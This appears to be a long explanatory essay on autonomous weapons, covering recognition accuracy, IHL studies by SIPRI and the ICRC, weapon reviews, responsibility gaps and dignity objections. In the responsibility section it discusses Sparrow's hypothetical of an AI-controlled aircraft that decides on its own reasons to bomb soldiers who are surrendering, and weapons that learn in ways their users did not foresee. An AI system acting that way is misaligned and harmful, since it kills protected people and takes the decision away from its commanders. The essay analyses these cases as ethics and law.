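Arkin is right that perfection is the wrong standard, since the law does not demand it of soldiers either. But remotely piloted drones are another alternative to frightened soldiers. Their operators are also out of danger and can wait before firing, and a person still chooses the target. A software flaw may cause more widespread mistakes than one soldier's rage, because it affects every weapon that runs the software rather than a single patrol.

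The law already requires attackers to compare the available weapons. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to choose a feasible alternative over an autonomous weapon if the alternative would reduce civilian harm by allowing a person to intervene. The same reasoning could one day support Arkin, because if an autonomous weapon proved safer for civilians than every feasible alternative, the duty to minimise harm might oblige an army to use it.

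### Evidence on recognition in battle

Sharkey wrote before most of the recent progress in image recognition, so his claims about sensors and software need up-to-date evidence. Very little is public, and as of late 2026 no armed force appears to have published combat error rates for software that distinguishes civilians from combatants or recognises surrender.

The best-known accuracy figures are for tanks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven system, which did much worse in snow. These figures are probably out of date, and a tank is much easier to classify than a farmer with a rifle. Lavender's alleged 10% error rate was for marking suspected militants from intelligence data, not for recognising people through a weapon's sensors.

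Autonomous weapons usually target missiles, radars and ships, and success against these targets is little evidence that the weapons can recognise people. They may also perform worse in war than in peacetime tests. The ICRC notes that enemies try to hack weapons, feed them false signals and deceive their sensors, which makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable than similar civilian technology.

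Bruun and colleagues report that some states and experts think machines may come to match or surpass people at recognising targets. This is plausible, especially for objects, so basing a permanent ban on the claim that machines cannot recognise targets well enough would be risky. But Arkin's supporters cannot yet point to combat data showing that machines recognise a surrender as well as soldiers do.

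### What SIPRI's legal studies conclude

SIPRI's two main legal studies examined what IHL already requires, without deciding whether states need a new treaty. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac concluded in 2021 that lawful use of an autonomous weapon depends on three conditions. Users must be able to foresee whether the weapon's effects would break the law. They must be able to manage its operation so that each attack respects distinction, proportionality and precautions. And it must be possible to trace what the weapon does back to particular people, so that someone can answer for violations.

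The 2023 study drew on government proposals and the workshop in Stockholm, which brought together 27 legal experts in November 2022. Bruun and colleagues asked what the law permits, prohibits and requires, and found agreement on general principles but not on how to apply them:

| | Broad agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | People may rely on autonomous functions for parts of a targeting decision, but not without limit | Where the limit lies, and whether it comes from the law or from today's technology |
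| Prohibits | Weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit | Whether a class of objects can be a "specific" objective, and whether unpredictability alone makes a weapon unlawful |
| Requires | Users must reasonably foresee and limit the effects | How much uncertainty they may accept, and how long before a strike they may make their judgements |

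Whether many autonomous weapons are lawful could depend on what counts as a "specific" objective. Some experts thought the phrase could cover a class of targets, which would allow a munition to search for any tank of a certain type. Others warned against combining separate targets into one objective. Their view might rule out a weapon that attacks several distinct targets in the same mission. All appeared to agree that the law prohibits a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves.

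Participants also listed what a user should know, including what kinds of people or objects the weapon might attack, what could trigger a strike, how the surroundings might affect it, and how it might fail. They did not expect commanders to understand the code. A commander who knew that a munition often mistook buses for troop carriers could keep it away from roads without understanding its software.

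### Whether the law itself demands human judgement

Neither study settles whether IHL requires people to make the legal judgements themselves. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two views. The first is that IHL regulates effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines that avoids unlawful harm. The second is that the law also requires people to evaluate attacks, however well a machine might do it.

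Supporters of requiring human control cite Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They add that applying terms such as "excessive" requires value judgments, and that a machine cannot be held responsible. Some also cite the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where treaties do not.

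The United States and the United Kingdom reply that the rules do not prevent heavy reliance on machines, as long as decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. According to Bruun and colleagues, both states also hold that a person may exercise judgement well before a weapon engages its target, if the technology and circumstances allow it.

The treaty's wording does not clearly favour either side. It places the duty on people, but people often use machines to carry out their duties, as a pilot does with radar. The duty to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful more strongly supports requiring human involvement, because nothing can become apparent to a person who receives no information after launch. Germany has argued, however, that a weapon can lawfully deactivate itself where necessary.

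The disagreement would matter most if a weapon could recognise surrender better than any soldier. On the effects-based view, an army could then let the weapon attack soldiers without supervision, while the other view would still require a person to judge the attack reasonably close in time to the strike.

### The ICRC's answer and UNIDIR's questions

In a position paper first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, the ICRC argues that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody needs to intervene after activation, people must make that assessment beforehand, for every strike the weapon might carry out anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

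The argument depends partly on what counts as an attack. The ICRC counts each time a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates the weapon. The United States has said that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Under the American reading, the user might therefore be able to assess a whole series of strikes together, while under the ICRC's, the user must generally consider each one.

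The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, for two reasons. The first is that software working from a general target profile cannot reliably interpret gestures and context, though engineers might eventually disprove this. The second is that the user cannot assess, when activating the weapon, the status of an unknown person who will trigger a strike later. Better software would not answer the second argument unless the law allowed the machine to make that assessment, and governments disagree about whether it does.

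In 2023, SIPRI recommended that governments test their interpretations of the law on concrete scenarios. UNIDIR's compendium *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, published in July 2026, gives them material for doing so. It describes 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Each comes with legal questions but no answers, and the compendium takes no position of its own. Users can vary factors such as the weather, the quality of intelligence and the presence of civilians to see when their conclusions change.

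Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a scenario in which troops assault 500 metres of trenches and bunkers in mountain fog. The nearest settlement is hours away, so limiting the weapon to places without civilians would not restrict the attack. But the trenches may hide wounded soldiers and a small medical post. The questions include whether the weapon would aim at people, equipment or bunkers, and whether it could recognise someone who was out of the fight. The ICRC's proposals would rule out a weapon designed to attack the soldiers directly. A government that considers the problem technical might permit one if its sensors worked well enough in fog.

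Another scenario resembles the case of the civilian with a rifle. Sensors detect a group walking along a forest trail at dusk, carrying long, unidentified objects. Villagers live nearby and move about irregularly. Communications are intermittent, so an operator may not be able to take a second look. In a third scenario, soldiers have to protect a supply convoy on a road that civilians are still using, where the enemy may be hard to tell apart from other people.

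The compendium leaves each government to supply the details of its own weapons and military rules, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the forest trail because one assumed much better sensors. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask users to state such assumptions openly, which would at least show whether a disagreement is about the law or the technology. They also ask whether an autonomous weapon would be at least as reliable at complying with the law as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. Arkin's standard is similar, but compares the machine only with soldiers.

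### Legal reviews of new weapons

Armed forces are supposed to discover many of these problems before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty also binds states outside the treaty, but the United States, which is not a party, has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

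Reviewers check whether the weapon is banned by a treaty, would cause unnecessary suffering or would be indiscriminate by nature. They consider its expected use as well as its design. Article 36 prescribes no method, but Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac list good practices, including starting early, involving several disciplines, relying on empirical evidence and, if possible, testing the weapon independently. They also note that relatively few states were known to conduct reviews regularly as of 2021.

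An autonomous weapon is harder to test than a bomb because its behaviour depends on its surroundings. A reviewer who approves the weapon after tests in a desert has learned little about how it would behave in a town. Testing a bomb, by contrast, can show how far its fragments travel, and the result should hold for other bombs of the same design.

The required number of trials can also be very large. By a standard statistical rule, *n* independent trials without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the classifier in the earlier example is wrong about fewer than one civilian in 9,900, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 civilians without a mistake. The civilians and conditions in the tests would also have to resemble those in the war.

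Software that learns makes weapon reviews harder still. If engineers retrain a classifier after the review, the earlier results may no longer describe the weapon soldiers use. The ICRC says states must conduct a new review if a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Repeating the review is manageable if engineers update the software once a year, but burdensome if they update it every week to keep up with enemy decoys.

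If a weapon continues to learn after activation, there is no time to review it again. The ICRC thinks that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature if it could begin to apply force in ways its user did not foresee. Bruun and colleagues report that several experts at SIPRI's workshop took a similar view, but a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if developers tested this ability before deployment. Developers could instead freeze the software before each mission, so that soldiers launch the same weapon that reviewers examined. This would prevent changes during the attack but would not remove errors already in the software.

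Even a thorough review approves a weapon only for its expected uses. An officer who wants to send an approved munition over a particular town must still find out who is there, decide whether the expected harm would be excessive, and consider whether another weapon would endanger fewer civilians.

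## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

If an officer sends an approved munition over a town and it kills people whom the law protects, someone ought to answer for their deaths. The machine cannot, and governments in the Geneva talks agree that people remain accountable. But many people contribute to such an attack, and perhaps none of them chose the victims or foresaw what would happen. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes a serious wrong but no person deserves the blame. They disagree about whether autonomous weapons create such gaps and whether that would make it wrong to use them.

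### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The bombing is not a mistake. The machine understands the situation and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the deaths would frighten other soldiers. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should stand trial, and argues as follows:

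1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in a war.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow gives moral and practical reasons for the first premise. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and relatives are entitled to know why the victims died and who is responsible. In practice, courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the culprits. Sparrow allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible.

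The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then whoever uses it takes on that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Commanders are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, such as artillery shells that may land off target. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence but do not determine its actions, and it would be unfair to punish the commander for its choice.

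Sparrow argues that the machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a human soldier's death, so armies would gain little by sending it to war instead.

Sparrow admits that an army could simply decide to hold the commander responsible. The victims would then have someone to blame, but the commander might go to prison for something they could not control. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the commanders who order their use.

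Sparrow's argument uses "autonomous" in a more demanding sense than the ICRC's definition. He means future machines with something like beliefs, desires and values of their own, and he accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new ethical questions. A munition that homes in on radar signals is like artillery in this respect, and someone could accept the whole argument without objecting to a ship's missile defences. A weapon run by an AI that plans and learns for itself would be closer to his example.

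### Between a tool and a person

The argument depends on machines that are autonomous enough to relieve their commanders of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear it. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that such machines are possible. If a machine is an agent that can respond to moral reasons, it bears responsibility itself, and it may also have rights, so making it fight could be a serious wrong. If it is not an agent, it makes no decisions of its own, and the people involved are responsible to the extent that they should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. Robillard favours the view that the machines are not agents, and sees no moral difference between a decision procedure run by software and one carried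 out by an office full of workers.

But agency may come in degrees. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control, but who do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Child soldiers do not clearly fit either of Robillard's two categories, agents and non-agents.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that there is a middle category but deny that it excuses commanders. On their view, people who arm an agent that is not competent to use weapons are responsible for what it does. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is plainly responsible for the killings carried out by the children he abducted and armed. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone.

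This is a good answer to Sparrow's third premise if the commander knows, or should know, that the machine is not competent, but it is less convincing if the machine has passed every test and then acts in a way nobody expected.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander is at least partly responsible even for a weapon's unexpected actions. He assumes, like Sparrow, that responsibility requires control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region controls whether anyone there faces the risk of being bombed, but not whether the weapon bombs one particular column, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another column or none.

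Himmelreich compares the commander with a killer who switches on a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which captive dies but is obviously responsible. The comparison is imperfect, because one of the captives is certain to die, whereas the weapon may not kill anyone unlawfully. The commander controls only whether to launch it and so create the risk. Himmelreich accepts much of this. He thinks the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for the bombing as such.

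His other example is closer to an ordinary military decision. The leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save a climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if the decision was reckless or negligent.

Himmelreich adds that commanders can foresee mistakes, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test their weapons and tell commanders how reliable the weapons are. Knowing that something might go wrong probably creates a duty to explain, but it seems insufficient for blame, which should depend on whether the commander could have foreseen roughly the kind of error that occurred.

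### Failures that nobody is to blame for

Simpson and Müller accept that some unjustified deaths may be nobody's fault, but they deny that this makes a weapon impermissible. They draw on how people assign blame for engineered products. If a bridge marked for 5 tons collapses because someone drives a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood that comes about once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building it to survive such a flood would have been wasteful.

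In the same way, regulators would decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in suitable conditions. If they all did so and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller apply this only to machines whose goals people have set. They require the weapon to expose enemy civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and the risk to be as low as technology allows.

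They do not think it is enough to reduce the total number of deaths. They discuss policies for a population of 20 million:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

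Shifting the risk saves more lives than reducing it equally, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the sake of everyone else. Reducing the risk unequally benefits some people more than others but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could reduce risk unequally, removing it for one side's soldiers and lowering it for the other side's civilians.

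Whether autonomous weapons pass Simpson and Müller's test depends on the total risk, not on the error rate per attack. In a hypothetical case, human crews carry out 1,000 attacks and 2% of these wrongly kill one civilian, for a total of 20 deaths. If cheap autonomous weapons make 5,000 attacks possible and only 1% wrongly kill one civilian, the total is 50. A more accurate weapon could therefore still fail the test.

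### Blame, guilt, explanation and compensation

The replies to Sparrow are easier to assess if one separates the kinds of responsibility that might be missing:

| What may be missing | What it depends on | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Whether someone acted wrongly, for example through negligence | Anyone who failed to do their part, but sometimes nobody |
| Criminal guilt | Whether someone committed a crime with the required state of mind | Only a person whose conduct fits the crime |
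| A duty to explain | Whether someone chose to take the risk | The commander, on Himmelreich's account |
| Compensation | Whether someone is obliged to pay for the harm | The state or the manufacturer, even without blame |

Simpson and Müller illustrate the last row with a malaria drug that may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. The company may be right to sell it and still owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates.

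Sparrow bases his first premise on two demands, and Himmelreich's reply meets the demand for respect better than the demand for prosecution. An officer who explains the decision gives the relatives at least part of the answer they are entitled to, whether or not anyone is to blame. But an explanation will not deter war crimes as punishment might.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This could guarantee that someone explains what happened, resigns or pays compensation, but agreeing to be punished does not make an innocent person guilty of a crime.

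### Intent, recklessness and command

SIPRI examined the legal side of the problem in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022). People who develop or use an autonomous weapon could be guilty of a war crime if they intend to attack protected people, or if they know that the harm to civilians will be excessive. Convicting anyone is much harder if nobody wanted the harm.

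Suppose a munition kills soldiers who are surrendering. A commander who knew they were surrendering and sent it to kill them acted with intent. A commander who knew the munition often missed signs of surrender, expected some soldiers to give up and launched it anyway was reckless, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A commander who never read the warning about this flaw was negligent.

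The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. A person who knows that a consequence will occur "in the ordinary course of events" can meet this standard, but most lawyers think that recklessness does not. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians. Bo and colleagues report that whether recklessness is enough is still disputed, and that unpredictable weapons make the question more pressing. They add that the war crime of indiscriminate attacks has no agreed international definition, and that failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime.

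Launching many weapons complicates the question of what an officer knew. If each munition has a 5% chance of attacking someone who has surrendered, an officer who launches one does not know that this will happen, but an officer who launches 200 can expect about ten such attacks and be almost certain of at least one. A court would have to decide whether to judge the launches separately or together.

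Under command responsibility, superiors can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not easily apply to an autonomous weapon, because a machine cannot commit a crime. It could still apply to a commander who learns that an operator is using the weapon to kill prisoners and does nothing.

### The responsibility of states

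A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations if that conduct is attributable to it, as the conduct of its armed forces is. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual, or prove fault unless the rule in question requires it. The state must end the violation and make full reparation for the injury. Bo and colleagues describe this as the baseline form of responsibility for violations of IHL, and it is well suited to attacks in which many people each played a small part.

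Responsibility still requires a breach of the law, and an unintended death is not always one. The proportionality rule concerns the harm attackers expected, not the harm they caused. Some lawyers also think the ban on attacking civilians covers only deliberate attacks. The United States has argued that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm even when a malfunction causes it.

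The American position is reasonable for failures that careful people could not have prevented. If governments applied it more broadly, they would have less reason to find out how their weapons fail. Some experts would therefore judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Commanders could not then plead ignorance they could easily have corrected, but experts have not agreed on this standard.

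Even a clear breach may have no consequences. States do not have to publish their weapon reviews, and no body monitors whether they train their troops properly. Bo and colleagues note that other states are unlikely to bring a claim over poor training or a missing review unless the failure led to an injury.

### Duties from development to investigation

Bo and colleagues spent a year on the project, which included interviews and an online workshop in February 2022. Responsibility for an attack, they argue, depends on decisions that people make long before it, so it matters who has to do what at each stage:

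| Stage | Who acts | What they have to do | Where tracing responsibility may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Engineers and programmers | Build a weapon that users can direct at military targets | A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in certain cases, for example if the state directed it |
| Review | The state's lawyers and technical experts | Determine whether the weapon is lawful | There is no agreed method |
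| Preparation | The state and senior officers | Train troops, provide legal advice and organise the chain of command | It is unclear how much technical knowledge people need |
| Attack | Planners, commanders and operators | Verify targets, assess the expected harm and take precautions | Lawyers disagree about whether one commander must make all the legal judgements or several people can share them |
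| Investigation | The state | Investigate and prosecute war crimes | The software may be too opaque to show what went wrong |

Some of these failures result from unsettled law, which better engineering would not fix. If lawyers cannot agree on what a commander had to do, a complete record of the commander's actions will not show whether they were a violation. Autonomous weapons might make it easier to establish the facts, though, because their digital logs could record who set which limits and when. Bo and colleagues think the overall effect on investigations is poorly understood.

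They recommend that states work out who should do what, when and where, and share information about how they review weapons, train troops and investigate incidents. States should also specify the standards of knowledge and care they expect from each person involved. If certain technical features make it too difficult to trace a violation to people, states could consider this when deciding which weapons to prohibit.

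### One attack, from the developer to the state

Suppose a defence ministry contracts a company to develop a munition that attacks enemy soldiers. In tests it attacks 30 of 100 actors pretending to surrender, and the company reports this. A ministry lawyer approves the munition only for missions in which an operator can call it off, but the troops' instructions leave out this condition. A commander whose radio links are jammed launches the munition over a trench, and it kills five soldiers with their hands raised.

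The developer disclosed the flaw, so it deserves little blame. If it had hidden the flaw to win the contract, it would deserve much of the blame and might be liable under national law. Its engineers would probably still not be war criminals unless they intended such killings or knew they would happen.

The lawyer also did the job properly. Approving the munition without conditions would have been negligent, and the state might then have breached its duty to review new weapons, but a poor review is not a war crime. The person who wrote the instructions made the worst mistake, and that person neither built nor launched the weapon.

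The commander had to take feasible precautions, which arguably include finding out what the munition does when soldiers surrender. A commander who never asked deserves some blame, while one who asked and received a false answer probably deserves none but still owes the families an explanation. Neither intended to kill people who were surrendering, so the International Criminal Court is unlikely to convict them. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt might convict a commander who had seen the test results.

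The state has the weakest excuse. Its officials knew about the failure rate, so it would be hard to call the deaths an unforeseeable malfunction. The state also failed to pass on a condition its own lawyer had set. It could owe reparation even if no court identified the person who wrote the instructions.

Quite possibly, nobody would go to prison for these deaths, because information had been lost and the standard of intent is demanding, not because the machine chose freely. The same could happen with a badly labelled bomb. Autonomy makes the problem more likely because people decide more of the attack in advance and a commander depends on more decisions by others.

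### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, presented participants in the United States, Japan and Germany with a case based on Sparrow's. The participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the people who worked with it.

Such answers cannot establish who really is responsible, and the participants were not judges with access to test reports and orders. But they suggest that an army could deflect some public criticism by blaming its software. Robillard worries about a similar effect on designers and officers. If they think of a weapon's actions as separate from their own decisions, they may not ask what they should have done differently.

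### A ban or duties assigned in advance

If Sparrow's argument is sound, it supports a ban on weapons that form their own goals or learn to make choices nobody could have predicted, but not on every weapon that selects a target. Commanders can fairly answer for a munition with a fixed target profile and well-understood flaws. A ban would also leave civilians at greater risk if the weapons turned out to be safer for them. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that refusing to use AI may itself be culpable where AI could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces.

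For most weapons that armed forces could use soon, the better remedy is to assign duties before the attack. States could name the officer who must authorise each mission, record what that officer knew about the weapon and its flaws, and preserve the weapon's logs. They could also agree to compensate victims without requiring proof of fault, and make it a crime to launch a weapon recklessly. These measures would cover all four kinds of responsibility better than current law does, although some deaths would still be nobody's fault.

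An officer named as responsible for an autonomous weapon needs the information to judge the risk, time to consider it and the authority to refuse to deploy the weapon. An officer who receives no test results and cannot refuse the mission would be a scapegoat, which is the injustice to commanders that Sparrow feared.

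## Human dignity and the objection to machines killing people

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills an enemy soldier who is walking to the front with a rifle, far from any civilian. The law allows the attack, the weapon works as intended, and an officer accepts responsibility for launching it. Many critics believe the officer has still wronged the soldier. They usually call the wrong a violation of human dignity, meaning the worth that every person has and that others must respect. This objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so better engineering would not answer it. Critics disagree about what exactly the wrong is.

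### A decision that another person must weigh

Christof Heyns gave the best-known version in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He supposed that autonomous weapons could obey the law and save lives on average, and asked whether letting them decide whom to kill might still be inherently wrong. If it is, he wrote, no other consideration can justify using them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

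1. Before anyone uses lethal force, a person must deliberate and accept the moral cost of each life lost.
2. Machines cannot do this, because they "lack morality and mortality".
3. It is therefore wrong to leave the decision to a machine, even if the target is an enemy fighter.

Heyns noted that people let machines judge line calls in sport but not court cases, and that legal systems avoid trying defendants in their absence. When presenting the report, he said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He also worried that mercy would be lost, because soldiers sometimes behave better than the law requires, while a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do so.

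In later work, Heyns argued that the victims have no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. He added that the people on whose behalf the machine kills lose dignity too, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision. *Crimes of dispassion* similarly claims that autonomous weapons dehumanise both the people they kill and the people who use them, partly by making killing routine.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from the nature of law. Amanda Sharkey (2018) explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that Asaro thinks the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation and so presuppose human agents. He compares killing in war with a trial, in which justice requires a person to consider the evidence and reach an informed opinion. Even if software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro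 would use it only to advise a person.

### People as sensor data

The ICRC's version of the dignity objection concerns how the weapon identifies its victim. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, told AFP (2026) that autonomous weapons aimed at people reduce them to data, and that a machine process ultimately determines who lives and dies.

When a weapon selects people by a target profile, nothing about them matters except whether they match it, whereas a soldier may notice something that no rule mentions. While fighting in the First World War, the poet Robert Graves once had a German soldier in his sights who was taking a bath. The law allowed Graves to shoot, but he disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Human judgement did not save the German, but it gave him a chance of mercy that he would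 not have had under a target profile.

### Acting for the right reasons

*Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) explains that Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that would hold however good the machines became. They argue that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an attack. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, which they think machines lack. A machine might therefore choose the same targets as an ideal soldier and still not act for the reasons that justify killing them.

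They compare the machine with a sociopathic soldier who obeys every order and kills only lawful targets, but does not care that people die. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if its record was perfect.

Real soldiers, however, do not always have good motives. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Purves and Jenkins concede in a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. The argument from motives also depends on a disputed claim about machine minds, which may become harder to defend as AI systems improve.

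### Four ways to kill one soldier

These versions are easier to test on cases with the same outcome. In each of the following, one enemy soldier dies instantly, the attack is lawful and nobody else is hurt:

- A sniper watches the soldier through a scope and fires.
- An artillery officer learns that an enemy platoon is in a certain grid square and shells it.
- The soldier steps on a mine that someone buried a month ago.
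- A drone launched 40 minutes earlier detects a figure that matches its profile of an armed soldier, and dives.

| | Did a person decide to attack those who were there? | Did readings from the soldier trigger the strike? | Did a machine pick out the soldier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper | Yes, this soldier in particular | No | No |
| Artillery | Yes, as a group | No | No |
| Mine | No | Yes, pressure | Hardly, since any footstep would do |
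| Drone | No, only anyone who matched | Yes, such as shape and heat | Yes, by matching a profile |

Artillery is the hardest case for critics who argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. An officer who fires at a map reference never sees the soldiers there and could not notice one trying to surrender. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim individually, artillery and most bombing violate it. If a general decision to attack is enough, a commander who launches an autonomous drone also meets the requirement.

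The critics' best answer is that the artillery officer decided to attack people who were there. The officer did not know their names, but judged that attacking that platoon at that moment was worth the deaths. The drone's commander approved a description, and the people who would match it might not yet have arrived, so nobody decided that those particular people should die.

Heyns's argument, read this way, applies to some conventional attacks and exempts some autonomous ones. Gunners who shell a crossroads at intervals all night, in case somebody is using it, also attack whoever turns up, so critics should object to that as well. But a commander who sees a platoon in a field and launches a drone that can search only that field, and only for two minutes, has made much the same decision as the artillery officer.

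The ICRC's version separates the cases more neatly, because the mine and the drone react to their victims and a shell does not. It is harder to see why this difference matters morally. Shelling the area where someone happens to be does not seem more respectful than killing them because they match a profile, and the drone at least checks for signs that its victim is a soldier. The objection to treating people as data is most convincing when the data replace a person's judgement, and in that form it is close to Heyns's objection.

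The argument about reasons groups the mine with the artillery, since neither weapon chooses its victims and the only reasons involved are those of the people who used it. Oddly, this means the objection would apply to a mine able to spare civilians but not to an ordinary mine, because only the first chooses its victims. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this, but add that the objection has to be weighed against the lives of the civilians who would be spared.

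Skerker and colleagues use an unspoken contract between soldiers to explain how autonomous weapons differ from artillery. People normally have a right not to be attacked. Soldiers on opposing sides waive this right toward each other and accept duties in return. But nobody can waive the right toward something that cannot have duties, and Skerker and colleagues think a machine cannot have them because it has no life of its own from which to understand what life is worth. An officer also cannot pass the permission to attack on to a machine, just as a tax accountant may read a client's records but may not send them to another firm.

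This account does not rule out artillery, because a person still does the targeting. It also holds when soldiers kill out of hatred, because it depends on their capacity to understand what they do. But Skerker and colleagues assume that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, which other philosophers dispute, and they develop the account only for volunteers. They also concede that it does not apply to unsophisticated autonomous weapons, which are only a means by which a person kills. The drone in the example could well be one of these.

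### Whether dignity is the right word

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has been the main critic of these appeals to dignity. According to Amanda Sharkey, he objects to "inflationary" uses of the word, in which people apply it to humanity as a whole, equate it with all of morality or use it merely to express revulsion. For Birnbacher, dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a few basic rights, including the right not to be severely humiliated, the right not to be used merely as a means, and the right to a minimum of freedom and quality of life.

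Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians, who might live in constant fear of an unpredictable attack. He is less concerned about soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Remotely piloted drones and missiles can cause the same fear, so the violation does not depend on the weapon being autonomous.

Critics of autonomous weapons can answer part of Birnbacher's argument. Each strike kills a particular person, so they do not need to claim that humanity as a whole has dignity. Conscripts usually cannot opt out. But Birnbacher is right that the drone does not humiliate the soldier or cause more pain than a shell would. The critics therefore have to show that someone can be wronged without humiliation or added pain. A court that convicts a guilty defendant by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even though the verdict is correct. But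 nobody gets a hearing in war, so the example does not establish that an enemy soldier is entitled to a considered decision.

Pop makes a related complaint in a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapon systems*. If dignity means the intrinsic worth of beings who can choose for themselves, any force that interferes with their choices violates it. If it means the high rank that all people share, one could argue that being killed by a lesser entity is degrading, but campaigners do not usually argue this. Pop suggests leaving the word "dignity" out of the debate until people agree on its meaning.

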